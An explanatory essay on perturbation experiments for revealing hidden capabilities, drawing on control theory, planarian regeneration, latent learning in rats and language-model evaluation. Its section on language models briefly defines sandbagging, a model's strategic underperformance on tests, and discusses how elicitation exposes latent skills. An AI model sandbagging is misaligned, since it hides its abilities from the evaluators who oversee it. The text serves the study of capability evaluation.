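# Perturbation experiments that reveal hidden capabilities

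## What it means to reveal a capability by disturbing a system

In a perturbation experiment, researchers deliberately change a system's surroundings, inputs or parts and record how the system responds. Biologists run these experiments on embryos and animals, computer scientists on programs, and AI researchers on language models. Often the aim is to learn whether the system can do something it does not do when undisturbed.

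In his 1890 textbook, the American psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo heading for Juliet. The filings fly to the magnet and stick, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never move around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet if nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall in the way, he climbs it or finds another way around. For James, the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not lead to the magnet, while Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path to reach it.

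Without the card and the wall, Romeo and the filings both move towards their targets by the shortest route, so the two cases look the same. A single recording with an obstacle would give an observer who knew nothing about people or iron a reason to think Romeo more capable than the filings, which a thousand recordings of unobstructed approaches would not.

This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The straight approach is the *default behaviour* of both, meaning what a system does when nobody disturbs it or its usual surroundings. The card and the wall are *perturbations*. The filings' behaviour is *hard-wired*, meaning it follows one fixed course even when circumstances change. Romeo's detour shows a *capability*, which is something a system can do under some attainable conditions, whether or not it does it under ordinary ones. He had that capability even when there was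 no wall.

A *goal state* is a state that a system tends to reach or keep despite disturbances. The term doesn't imply conscious purpose. The goal state of a thermostat-controlled room is the set temperature, and if someone opens a window in winter, the heating runs for longer. What counts as the goal depends partly on the timescale. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) gives the example of a cheetah, whose goal can be described with equal legitimacy as catching prey or producing offspring.

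Timescale is also one part of the *measurement window*, which is the duration, conditions, recorded variables and resolution of an observation. An observer who left a minute after the wall went up, while Romeo was still standing in front of it, might well conclude that he, like an iron filing, could not get around it.

### The claim that only experiments can settle the matter

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) generalize from such examples, arguing that problem-solving abilities "cannot be inferred from strictly observational data" and that researchers have to demonstrate them in experiments that disturb the system. Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University who studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, and David Resnik works at the US National Institutes of Health. They are answering critics who suspect them of mistaking complexity and unpredictability for intelligence,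 and they reply that looking complex is no reason to credit a system with any ability.

On this view, people who deny an ability also need experimental evidence. They cannot dismiss it on the ground that cells or programs are the wrong kind of thing to have it. Levin (2022) had argued similarly in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that neither a system's origin nor its composition is a definitive guide to what it can do, and that an estimate of its intelligence reveals as much about the observer's limitations as about the system.

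The logic of the claim about observation is sound. If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour under ordinary conditions, watching for longer under those conditions cannot separate them. But the claim depends heavily on the phrase "strictly observational", because obstacles also turn up by accident. Someone who happens to see Romeo meet a fallen tree learns much of what an experimenter would have learned, though with less certainty about the cause, since other things may have changed at the same time. Knowing the mechanism can also sometimes replace a test. An engineer with a thermostat's circuit diagram can predict what it will do when the window opens.

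Levin and Resnik answer the engineer by pointing to biological cases in which people knew the relevant genes and proteins but discovered the abilities only by testing for them. These cases do not prove that understanding a mechanism could never be enough. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that ordinary behaviour alone is often a poor guide to what a system can do.

Ruling out a capability is hard in practice because nobody can try every disturbance. A *null result*, a test in which the capability did not appear, is evidence against the capability under the conditions tested. How strongly it counts against the capability under other conditions depends on how good the tested conditions were.

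None of this requires assuming that the system under test is highly intelligent. Levin and Resnik require only persistence and plasticity for a minimal degree of intelligence. Persistence means continuing towards a goal despite difficulties. Plasticity means being able to reach the goal from different starting points and being open to having the goal changed. A thermostat qualifies, unlike a chunk of granite. Biologists dispute whether "intelligence" is a sensible word for this, but the claim about evidence doesn't depend on the word.

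### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, a system's underlying knowledge or capacity, from *performance*, what the system actually does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with slips of the tongue. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb. The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with four nested clauses because working memory runs out. But an English speaker who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself. All three are failures of performance, and counting them would not show which one reflects missing competence.

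Psychologists who study infants often meet this problem. Babies drop their favourite toys without any sign of concern about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands, so dropping toys doesn't show whether they expect unsupported things to fall. Experimenters therefore put on small puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and measured how long the infants looked. The infants stared longer at the floating objects. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. That is a generous reading, since a longer stare is weaker evidence than an action, but it does show that the infants told the two scenes apart, which nobody could have learned from watching them drop toys.

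*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can differ from competence, since a student can perform well by cheating and a competent student can perform badly because of panic.

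Capability, as defined above, is close to competence in this sense, but it refers to attainable conditions instead of ideal ones. A student who fails a mental arithmetic problem but solves it at once with pen and paper has the capability, because pen and paper are attainable. Ideal conditions might include an unlimited memory, which nobody can supply. An ability that no attainable conditions would bring out is of little interest to an experimenter, and it is hard to see what evidence there could be for or against it.

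### From a disturbance to a conclusion

The inference from a perturbation has three steps:

1. Work out what a fixed system would do after the disturbance, preferably before running the test.
2. Record what this system did.
3. Look for anything else that could explain the difference.

People tend to skimp on the last of these. A nineteenth-century experiment that James describes shows why it matters. Physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, which had only its spinal cord to control its legs. The frog wiped the acid off with its right foot. James thought such movements were almost as regular as those of a jumping-jack, a toy whose legs twitch when someone pulls the string. The physiologists then cut off the right foot and applied the acid again.

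Pflüger and Lewes, two writers of the time, described what a fixed mechanism would do. If irritating the skin on the right side triggers only the right leg, then after the amputation the right stump should wave about and the left leg should stay still. The stump often did wave about, but in many frogs, after a pause, the left foot came across and wiped the knee. Pflüger and Lewes inferred that the leg had been moving in order to remove the acid.

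The result counts against a single trigger wired to a single leg, but it is much weaker evidence of purpose. The spinal cord might contain a second fixed reflex that moves the opposite leg whenever the irritation lasts long enough, and a frog with both reflexes would do exactly what these frogs did. James declined to say whether the two writers had done justice to the premises. To get stronger evidence of purpose, an experimenter would have to use disturbances so unusual that no ready-made reflex is likely to cover them. In almost any test of this kind, the success may also be luck, or the disturbance may have supplied the ability it was meant to reveal.

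A perturbation can also lower the estimate of what a system can do. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not start speaking English, and for a long time one could blame the shape of their vocal tract. In a project that Firestone recounts, researchers removed that obstacle by having a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky raised in a human household and teaching him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with the same amount of experience, and he never acquired the rules for building complex sentences. The most obvious explanation, the vocal tract, could not account for these limits. Firestone concludes only that one may now feel safer in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, which is suitably cautious given that the project involved one animal and one course of teaching.

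### The terms needed for language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns input into output. A *prompt* is the input text that someone gives the model. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the weights, which a new prompt does not. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *Sandbagging* is strategic underperformance on a test, which may be arranged by the model's developer or arise from the model itself.

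A benchmark score measures performance, and it can understate competence for mundane reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* lists prompt format, context length (how much text the model has to process at once) and restrictions on the form of the answer among the factors that affect the score. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared easier and harder ways of testing the same skill. For grammar, the harder test shows the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asks which is better, 1 or 2, while the easier test checks which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. The harder tests gave lower scores for grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning, and the gap was widest for models with fewer weights and less training data.

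*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that high accuracy also does not establish competence if the experimenter has not controlled for shallow shortcuts. Changing the task is one way to check, but the results can be disputed. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which the solver works out how one string of letters has changed and applies the same change to another. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, saw the models' performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Giving a model such a tool is another perturbation, and it can help show whether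 the models failed at counting or at analogy.

Some researchers now build the disturbance into the score. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) deals with models that handle images as well as text, and with tasks that depend on simpler ones, in the way that judging which of two objects is nearer depends on finding them both. It defines capability on a task X as

P(X = 1 | do(A = a)),

the probability of success when the experimenter sets the state A of the simpler tasks by hand. Leaving them alone gives the model's "natural" score, which corresponds to its default behaviour. Supplying correct answers to them gives an "intrinsic" score, and supplying false ones gives a "resilience" score. Suppose a model scores 40% naturally and 85% with correct answers supplied. Then most of its failures come from the earlier steps, and the natural score by itself would have hidden that.

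A single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a model has a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer could have caused the failure. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the average score over many questions and prompt wordings is significantly above a baseline and remains so under small rewordings. This is stricter than asking whether a model can do something under *some* attainable conditions, because a model that succeeds with one unusual prompt but fails with all the ordinary ones would not meet the threshold.

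The paper calls a capability "latent" if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity while it runs, can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Capabilities that appear after fine-tuning are hard to classify, because a small amount of extra training might unlock a skill the model already had or teach it a new one.

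## Why undisturbed behaviour can hide a goal or a skill

A system's goal can stay hidden because nothing pushes the system away from it, or because the system cancels each push before anyone notices an effect. A skill can stay hidden because the system never has occasion to use it. A heated room is a good model of a hidden goal, and a combination lock is a good model of a hidden skill.

### Two heaters with the same record

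Suppose that the temperature T of a room is the sum of two contributions:

T = d + u

Here d is the temperature the room would have without heating, which depends on the weather, and u is the number of degrees the heater adds. Heater A always adds the same amount. Heater B contains a thermometer and has a target temperature T∗. It adds

u = G(T∗ − T),

where G, the *gain*, is the number of degrees of heating it supplies for each degree by which the room falls short of the target. Real rooms take time to warm up, and these equations describe them only after they have settled.

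Let d be 11 degrees in both rooms. Heater A adds 9 degrees, so its room is at 20. Heater B has a target of 21 degrees and a gain of 9. When its room is at 20, one degree below the target, it also adds 9 degrees, so the room stays at 20. As long as d stays at 11, the heaters use the same amount of fuel and every reading from one room matches the reading from the other.

Then a cold spell lowers d by 10 degrees, to 1. Heater A goes on adding 9 degrees, and its room falls to 10. To find the temperature of the other room, put heater B's rule into the first equation and solve for T:

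T = d + G(T∗ − T)

T = (d + GT∗) / (1 + G)

With the new value of d, the temperature is (1 + 189)/10, or 19 degrees. The room has cooled by 1 degree instead of 10 because heater B now adds 18 degrees. In general, the temperature of this room changes by only 1/(1 + G) times the change in d.

Heater A is an *open-loop* system, meaning that it acts without checking the result. Heater B is a *closed-loop* system, which measures the result and corrects it. *Compensation* is the part of a disturbance's expected effect that the system's own response cancels:

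compensation = 1 − (actual change / change expected with no response) = G / (1 + G)

For heater B it is 90%. An experimenter who knows how far the room would have cooled can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the gain without opening the heater.

In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, William Powers derived a more general version for living things. His *loop gain* is how strongly an organism's output responds to its input, multiplied by how strongly that output affects the input. In experiments published in 1978, he estimated that his human subjects' loop gain was typically at least 30 in size, which means they cancelled about 97% of the disturbance.

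High compensation does not prove that a loop is closed. A third heater might read a thermometer outside the house and calculate how much heat to supply. It would hold the room steady through the cold spell without measuring the room's temperature. But if someone opened a window, it would supply no extra heat, because the weather had not changed, while heater B would respond as it does to any other loss of heat. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, makes the general point that controllers don't need to sense the causes of a disturbance, and that a controller that relied on sensing them would not counteract any it failed to sense.

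Some things resist disturbance without measuring anything. A ball at the bottom of a bowl moves a little when pushed and rolls back when released. Kennaway excludes such cases by reserving the term "control system" for devices that use a source of energy to hold a variable in place. That distinction seems reasonable, but it means that a compensation figure can only be interpreted with some knowledge of what is doing the compensating.

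### The paradox of good control

Ordinary records often conceal that heater B is regulating the temperature, even though the weather outside a real house varies. The better a system regulates a variable, the weaker the correlation tends to be between that variable and the disturbances the system is cancelling.

A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two quantities show no tendency to rise and fall together. Suppose that d varies with a standard deviation of 5 degrees and that the thermometer an observer uses has random errors with a standard deviation of half a degree. The equations above then give these results:

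| Gain of the heater | Cooling of the room when d falls by 10 degrees | Compensation | Correlation between d and the observer's readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no response) | 10 degrees | 0% | 0.995 |
| 1 | 5 degrees | 50% | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1 degree | 90% | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.3 degrees | 97% | 0.31 |
| 99 | 0.1 degrees | 99% | 0.10 |

The weather still affects the room in every row, but with a gain of 99 the effect is much smaller than the thermometer's errors. An observer with a modest number of readings would probably report no connection.

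With other controllers the correlation disappears even if the measurements are perfect. Kennaway simulated one that changes its output at a rate proportional to the error, and ran it for 1,000 simulated seconds against a smoothly varying random disturbance. The controlled variable had a correlation of 0.043 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the controller's output. He estimated that anything below about 0.05 was indistinguishable from zero. Yet in this simulation the disturbance and the output together completely determine the controlled variable.

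This happens because the controller eventually cancels any constant disturbance. The variable strays from its target only while the disturbance is changing, so the error follows the disturbance's rate of change, not its level. Over a long period, the level of a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its rate of change, because it rises through any given value about as often as it falls through it.

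The disturbance and the output had a correlation of −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other. An observer who recorded both would see that they were related but could easily get the mechanism wrong. Kennaway's example is a candle placed next to a room's thermostat. The rest of the room gets colder, and someone who has found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a candle detector in the furnace.

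These results are a problem for statistical methods that infer causes from observational data, because many of these methods assume *faithfulness*, roughly that where there is causation there will be correlation. A control system works by cancelling disturbances, so the usual defence of this assumption, that two causal effects would cancel exactly only by a rare coincidence, does not apply to it. Kennaway shows that collecting more data or changing the controller's settings does not restore the missing correlations.

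Economists know a version of this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, a blog post on monetary policy, quotes the economist Nick Rowe's account of it. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more oil when it is colder outside, but the amount of oil burned does not correlate with the indoor temperature. Anyone who relied on that lack of correlation would conclude that burning oil does not warm houses. The post argues that since the mid-1980s the US Federal Reserve has adjusted the money supply to offset changes in output and in the speed at which money circulates. If so, money growth and inflation could stop moving together even though one still affects the other.

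Powers drew a further conclusion that bears on experiments too. Suppose each unit of fuel warms the room by k degrees, so that T = d + ku. Heater B's output is then

u = G(T∗ − d) / (1 + kG),

which for a large gain is very nearly (T∗ − d)/k. The gain has dropped out. A graph of fuel against weather has a slope that depends on k, a property of the room, and hardly at all on the heater. Powers called this the behavioural illusion. Psychologists who vary a stimulus and plot the response may believe they are measuring the organism, when the shape of the curve comes mostly from its surroundings. How much of psychology this affects is open to argument, but the algebra is right for any system with a high gain. Powers's test for a controlled variable, which looks for a quantity that a disturbance ought to move but doesn't, puts the same algebra to use.

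### Skills that need the right input

The two heaters become easy to tell apart once the weather changes enough. But in 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that some uncertainty remains even when an experimenter can freely choose a system's inputs. His result concerns *finite-state machines*, which are always in one of a limited number of internal states. Each input either changes the machine's state or leaves it the same, and the observer sees only the outputs.

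A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with a light and two buttons, marked 0 and 1. Someone presses the buttons in various orders for an hour and finds that 0 turns the light off and 1 turns it on. A machine with two states would do this, but so would one with a few more states that behaves identically until someone presses 1 seven times in a row, after which the light never turns on again.

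Moore showed that this problem arises with any finite experiment on a machine, because there is always a different machine that would have given exactly the same outputs. One can build such a machine by copying the original, adding enough states to count the inputs, and making the copy do something new one step after the experiment ends.

A finite set of tests is enough if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. If two machines with at most n states each behave differently at all, some sequence of 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. An experimenter who can reset the machine can therefore learn everything about how it behaves by trying every sequence of that length. For a box with two buttons and at most 5 states, that takes 512 sequences. With at most 20 states, it takes about 550 billion, which may be impractical.

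A combination lock is a machine of this kind. Another lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare builds one with the code 0-1-1-0, using states that record how much of the code the latest inputs match. A lock with a four-digit decimal code can work the same way with five states, for zero to four matching digits. Someone who watches the lock without entering any digits will never see it open. If they know that the code has four digits, they can find it in at most 10,000 attempts, and trying 5,000 different codes without success rules out half the possibilities. If they don't know how long the code is, they can't conclude from any number of failed attempts that the lock has no code.

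A null result is therefore more informative when we know something about how the system is built. An engineer who opens the lock and counts its parts may not learn the code, but can say how long the search could take. Animals and language models have far too many possible states to search, so for them Moore's result is mainly a reason to be cautious about claiming that they cannot do something.

The choice of inputs also matters. Because this lock responds only to the last four digits entered, a carefully ordered string of 10,003 digits contains every possible code exactly once. A random string of the same length would miss about 37% of them.

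### Inputs that vary enough

*System identification* is the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of systems from records of their inputs and outputs. It requires *persistent excitation*, which means that the inputs have to vary enough, and in enough different ways, to show how the system responds over time.

Take a room that keeps a fraction a of its warmth from one hour to the next and gains b degrees for each unit of heating. If y is its temperature above that outdoors and u is now the number of units of heating, then

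next hour's y = ay + bu.

Suppose the heating stays at 10 units and the room stays 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. Every hour then gives the same equation, 20 = 20a + 10b, where a is the fraction of its extra warmth the room keeps after an hour and b is the number of degrees each unit of heating adds. One equation is not enough to find both a and b. The room might be draughty with a powerful heater (a = 0.5, b = 1) or well insulated with a weak one (a = 0.9, b = 0.2). If someone doubles the heating to 20 units, the draughty room will be 30 degrees warmer than outdoors an hour later, and the well-insulated one only 22. Measuring the temperature then gives a second equation, which is enough to solve for a and b.

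More complicated systems have more unknowns, so they need more varied inputs. Engineers call an input persistently exciting of order n if no fixed linear formula predicts each of its values from the n − 1 values before it. A constant input is of order 1, because each value repeats the last. A pure sine wave is of order 2, because any two successive values determine the next. A random input satisfies the condition for every n.

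In *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, Cipresso (2026) criticizes most psychological measurement for treating behaviour as a sign of fixed traits and summarizing it in a score. He proposes instead to put people in controlled environments, probably in virtual reality, and record how their actions and physiological signals develop as the environment changes. A researcher would fit a model to these records, then expose both the person and the model to disturbances not used in the fitting. The model would pass if its largest mismatch with the person was within a set tolerance.

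Cipresso also defines how informative a set of disturbances is. His measure takes the largest difference in behaviour that any disturbance in the set can produce between each pair of different models, and then the smallest of these differences across all pairs. If the result is zero, he says, some models will remain indistinguishable whatever the experimenter does. Heaters A and B cannot be told apart, for example, if nobody can change d. Taken literally, however, the definition gives zero for almost any model whose settings can vary continuously, because two models with nearly identical settings behave nearly identically. To avoid this, it would need to compare only models that differ by some minimum amount.

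The paper's demonstration is much narrower than its proposal. Cipresso simulated a simple linear system and fitted one model to its behaviour under varied inputs and another to its behaviour under nearly constant inputs. He then tested both models on new inputs, measuring the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one set of outcomes would have to shift to match the other. The distance was 0.35 for the model fitted with varied inputs and 1.62 for the other. The theory of persistent excitation predicts this result, and the test was favourable because the fitted models were of the same type as the system that produced the data.

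The paper reports no human data. Its applications to emotion, mental flexibility, stress and social interaction are suggestions for experiments, such as changing the rules of a task without warning or steadily increasing time pressure. As Cipresso acknowledges, modelling one person from many trials requires that the person stay much the same from one trial to the next. Unlike the simulated system, however, someone who has met a surprise rule change five times may well be ready for the sixth. Cipresso also lists designing informative and ethically acceptable disturbances as an open problem.

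### When natural variation is enough

A patient observer can sometimes learn everything an experimenter could, because disturbances also happen by accident, like the fallen tree in Romeo's path. The cold spell, which nobody arranged, distinguished heater A from heater B as well as any experiment. Natural variation is enough when it takes the system into conditions where the rival hypotheses predict noticeably different results, provided that the observer records the variation, can work out how it would have affected a system that didn't respond, and can rule out other causes.

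Each of these conditions can fail. If d varies by only half a degree, room A will vary by half a degree and room B by a twentieth of a degree, and the two will be hard to tell apart with a thermometer that has half-degree errors. Slow responses and coarse measurements can hide a difference even when the disturbance is large. A disturbance can also be too strong or too fast for the system to handle, and then heater B may look as ineffective as heater A.

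On cold days the people in a house may also shut the windows and light a stove, so a steady indoor temperature could be due to the heater or to the residents. An experimenter can separate the two by opening a window on days chosen by coin toss, because the toss doesn't depend on the weather or the stove. Variation that comes from the system's own corrections is especially misleading. The furnace in Rowe's house burns different amounts of oil all winter, but it burns more just when the house is losing more heat, so the record doesn't show how the oil affects the temperature.

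Finally, some conditions never arise on their own. A combination lock left alone will not receive its code, and an animal in a stable habitat may never meet a problem that requires a particular skill. Taranath (2025), in *On Questions of Predictability and Control of an Intelligent System*, makes this point about nervous systems. Observing an organism for long enough can sample the changes of state that occur naturally in one environment, but the organism may behave differently when the environment changes. Taranath conjectures that artificially disturbing the organism's neurons or behaviour could stand in for environments it has not met. He presents no data on this, and the substitute could be poor, since an electrode can put a nervous system into states that no environment would produce.

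## How the measurement window limits what can be seen

Whether an experiment reveals a capability depends on its measurement window as well as on the disturbance. Observers can miss a response that comes after they stop measuring or that changes something they aren't measuring.

The measurement window has four parts. *Duration* is how long the observation lasts. The *range of conditions* is the set of surroundings, inputs and incentives the system is exposed to in that time. The *variables recorded* are the quantities the observer writes down. *Resolution* is the smallest difference the record can show, whether between two temperatures, two moments or two animals. If any of these is too limited, a flexible system can look fixed.

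### Worms that lose their heads and grow new ones

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow any part of the body, including the head. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) kept *Dugesia japonica* planarians in a solution of barium chloride, and the worms' heads rapidly disintegrated. When the researchers left the worms in barium and kept the solution fresh, the worms grew new heads that barium did not harm. An experimenter who stopped when the first heads disintegrated would have concluded that the worms have no defence against barium.

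Barium blocks many of the channels through which potassium ions cross a cell's membrane. Cells use this flow to keep their interior at a negative voltage relative to the outside. According to the data record filed under the same title, the cells in the head lost most of this voltage, and the tissue then died by apoptosis, in which cells dismantle themselves. The new heads had a normal voltage even though the barium was still there. The researchers attribute the damage to *excitotoxicity*, in which nerve cells die from being overexcited. They think the new heads avoid it by moving ions across the membrane in other ways, including through a type of potassium channel that barium does not block.

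Emmons-Bell and colleagues tested parts of this explanation with drugs. When they blocked chloride and calcium channels, the original heads survived their first exposure to barium. When they blocked TRPM channels, another family of ion channels, adapted worms lost their tolerance. These results are better evidence for the mechanism than a list of genes whose activity changed, because the researchers intervened directly on the channels.

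The team measured RNA, the working copies that cells make of active genes, to see which genes the worms were using. They waited 35 days, until the new heads were complete, then cut the heads off and pooled material from 25 worms into each sample. One comparison group went without food for the same 35 days, which helped separate the effects of barium from those of hunger.

*Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, examined worms individually. The researchers kept 50 worms in separate dishes of 1 millimolar barium chloride (about 0.2 grams per litre) and 35 in separate dishes of spring water, all in the dark at 13°C for 23 days. Most of the worms in barium chloride lost their heads and regrew them. Some died, but the paper does not give the number.

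The team then compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six undivided worms from the spring water. Out of 39,721 genes, 69 were more active in the barium worms and 63 were less active. Several of the more active genes help move ions. One that regulates chloride channels was about nine times as active, and one for a proton channel about seven times. An immune gene also had one of the largest increases, possibly because bacteria were feeding on the remains of the old heads. Some of the changes may therefore not be part of how the worms adapted to barium.

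In a second experiment, the researchers kept 10 worms individually in barium and 90 in three groups of 30, changing the solution daily. After 16 days they measured RNA from three of the isolated worms and from four worms in each group. Only two RNA sequences differed consistently between isolated and grouped worms, so the worms evidently did not need company to regrow a head. But three isolated worms are too few to rule out moderate differences in gene activity. Because the team analysed only worms that had fully recovered, the comparison also could not show whether living in a group made a worm more likely to survive.

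Because of the same selection, the main result shows that these worms can grow a barium-tolerant head, but not how reliably they do it. The worms were clones, so inherited differences are unlikely to explain which ones succeeded.

It is harder to say how inventive the response is. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* argues that planarians are unlikely to have a built-in response to barium, because their ancestors would rarely have met it, and that their cells must somehow find the right few genes among thousands. That is plausible for barium itself, but overexcited nerve cells are a more general problem, and evolution may have equipped planarians with a standard response to it. The headless frog raised the same difficulty. Extending the window from a few days to a few weeks shows that the worms can recover, but does not settle how.

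### Rats with no reason to show what they knew

Waiting was enough to reveal the capability in the barium experiments, but it would not have revealed what the rats in another famous experiment had learned, because the conditions gave them no reason to use it.

In 1930 the American psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a study in which hungry rats ran through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and, according to Ormrod's textbook (2008), improved somewhat but kept making many errors. The third group found no food for the first ten days, and during that time they too seemed to be learning little.

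On day 11 the experimenters put food at the end of the maze for the third group, and on day 12 the group's errors fell sharply. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a figure from a psychology textbook, describes these rats as performing as well from day 12 onwards as those that had received food every day. In Ormrod's account, they went on to do better than the rats fed every day.

The result is informative because of its timing. On day 11, a rat could not know about the food until it reached the end of the maze, so it had found food only once when it started its run on day 12. The rats that were always fed had needed many rewarded runs to improve as much. The third group is therefore unlikely to have learned the maze from a single reward, and much more likely to have learned a good deal during the earlier runs. The group that never found food was the control, a comparison case without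 the perturbation. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the results over 22 days, and an observer could have watched a control rat for all 22 without seeing the learning that a single meal revealed in the third group.

Tolman called this *latent learning*. Psychologists who believed that animals learn an action because a reward follows it disputed it for decades. Some objected that the unrewarded rats did receive small rewards, such as being taken out of the maze at the end of a run. This could explain why they improved a little, but weak learning from a weak reward does not easily explain the sudden fall in errors on day 12.

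Clark Hull, the leading theorist on the other side, later gave incentives a separate role in his theory, so that a larger reward could make an animal act more vigorously on habits it already had. This change allowed a theory of habits to accommodate a sudden improvement. Other laboratories tried many variations on the experiment, and not all found latent learning.

Tolman also made a stronger claim, recounted in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, that the rats had formed a *cognitive map*, a mental picture of the maze's layout. The fall in errors after food was introduced showed that the rats had learned something, but it is weak evidence for a map, because a rat that had memorized a series of left and right turns would have improved in the same way. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by blocking the usual route or starting the rat from a different place.

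### Recording the wrong thing

The rats' scores were also hard to interpret because the experimenters counted entering a dead end as an error. It is an error only for a rat that is trying to reach the exit. If there is no food at the exit, a hungry rat has about as much reason to explore a dead end as to go anywhere else. The number of errors therefore depended on what the rat wanted as well as what it knew.

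When a system holds a variable steady, recording only that variable can make the system look inactive. In heater B's room, the fuel meter would have shown the response to the cold spell much more clearly than the thermometer.

The barium worms are a biological version of this. The researchers counted a worm as fully recovered when it looked the same to them as a worm that had never been in barium. Yet 132 genes differed in activity between the two, which a record of body shape alone would have missed.

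Planarians can reproduce by splitting in two, after which the tail piece grows a new head. In the same study, Kapsetaki and colleagues also compared six worms that had regrown from tails in plain water with undivided worms. More than ten days after regrowth began, the regrown worms looked complete, but 647 genes were more active in them than in the undivided worms and 1,206 were less active. Even gene activity may not be the right variable to measure. *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017) describes worms that passed anatomical and molecular tests as normal but regrew abnormally when cut.

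The more variables a study records, the larger or more consistent a real difference has to be to stand out. If an experimenter compares 39,721 genes between two identical groups and accepts any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 2,000 genes will appear to differ. Kapsetaki and colleagues used a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons and ignored changes smaller than a factor of 1.5.

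### Differences that the record blurs

How often an experiment observes its subject matters as much as how long it runs. Suppose that someone photographs a worm when it goes into barium and again 23 days later. Both pictures show a worm with a head, so barium seems to have had no effect. The window was long enough for the worm to lose its head and grow a new one, but two photographs taken at the start and end don't show this.

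Measuring RNA has a similar problem. It destroys the worm, so nobody can follow one animal's gene activity from the loss of its head to its recovery. The worms that had regrown in barium shared few of the gene changes seen in worms that had regrown from tails. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that the barium worms may have managed without genes that regrowth normally involves but does not need. They acknowledge that the worms may instead have used those genes at a different time and stopped before the sampling. The two groups also had different amounts to rebuild, since a tail piece has to replace much more than a head.

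Pooling animals also hides differences between them. Suppose a gene becomes six times as active in two worms out of 12 and does not change in the other ten. A pooled sample would show the gene to be about 1.8 times as active on average, as it would if every worm had responded weakly. The 2019 study pooled its worms, so it could not have detected such a split. The 2026 study did not pool its worms, and found that the 12 exposed to barium fell into a cluster of ten and a cluster of two with different patterns of gene activity. The researchers call this suggestive, which is appropriate given that one cluster contains only two worms. They also suggest that there are only a few solutions to the barium problem, rather than a different one for each worm, but testing this would require many more animals.

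### All-or-nothing scores

A scoring rule can have poor resolution too. Many tests count a task as a success only if every part of it is right. Suppose that a task has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p, and that success at one step does not affect the chances at another. The probability of completing the whole task is then

P(whole task) = pⁿ.

If the steps are independent, a system that gets each step right with probability p = 0.8 completes a ten-step task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If p rises to 0.9, the probability of completing the task rises to about 35%.

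An experimenter can get a finer measure by counting how many steps the system completes before its first error. The average is p + p² + … + pⁿ, because the system completes at least k steps with probability pᵏ. For ten steps, the two ways of scoring compare as follows:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten | Average number of steps before the first error |
| --- | --- | --- |
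| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 9.5 |

At the top of the table, real progress barely changes the all-or-nothing score. A system with p = 0.5 has a 91% chance of failing every one of 100 such tasks, and if it improves to 0.6, it still has a 55% chance. If p rose at a constant rate, someone who tested the system regularly would see its score stay nearly flat for a long time and then climb steeply, and might wrongly conclude that it had suddenly acquired a new ability.

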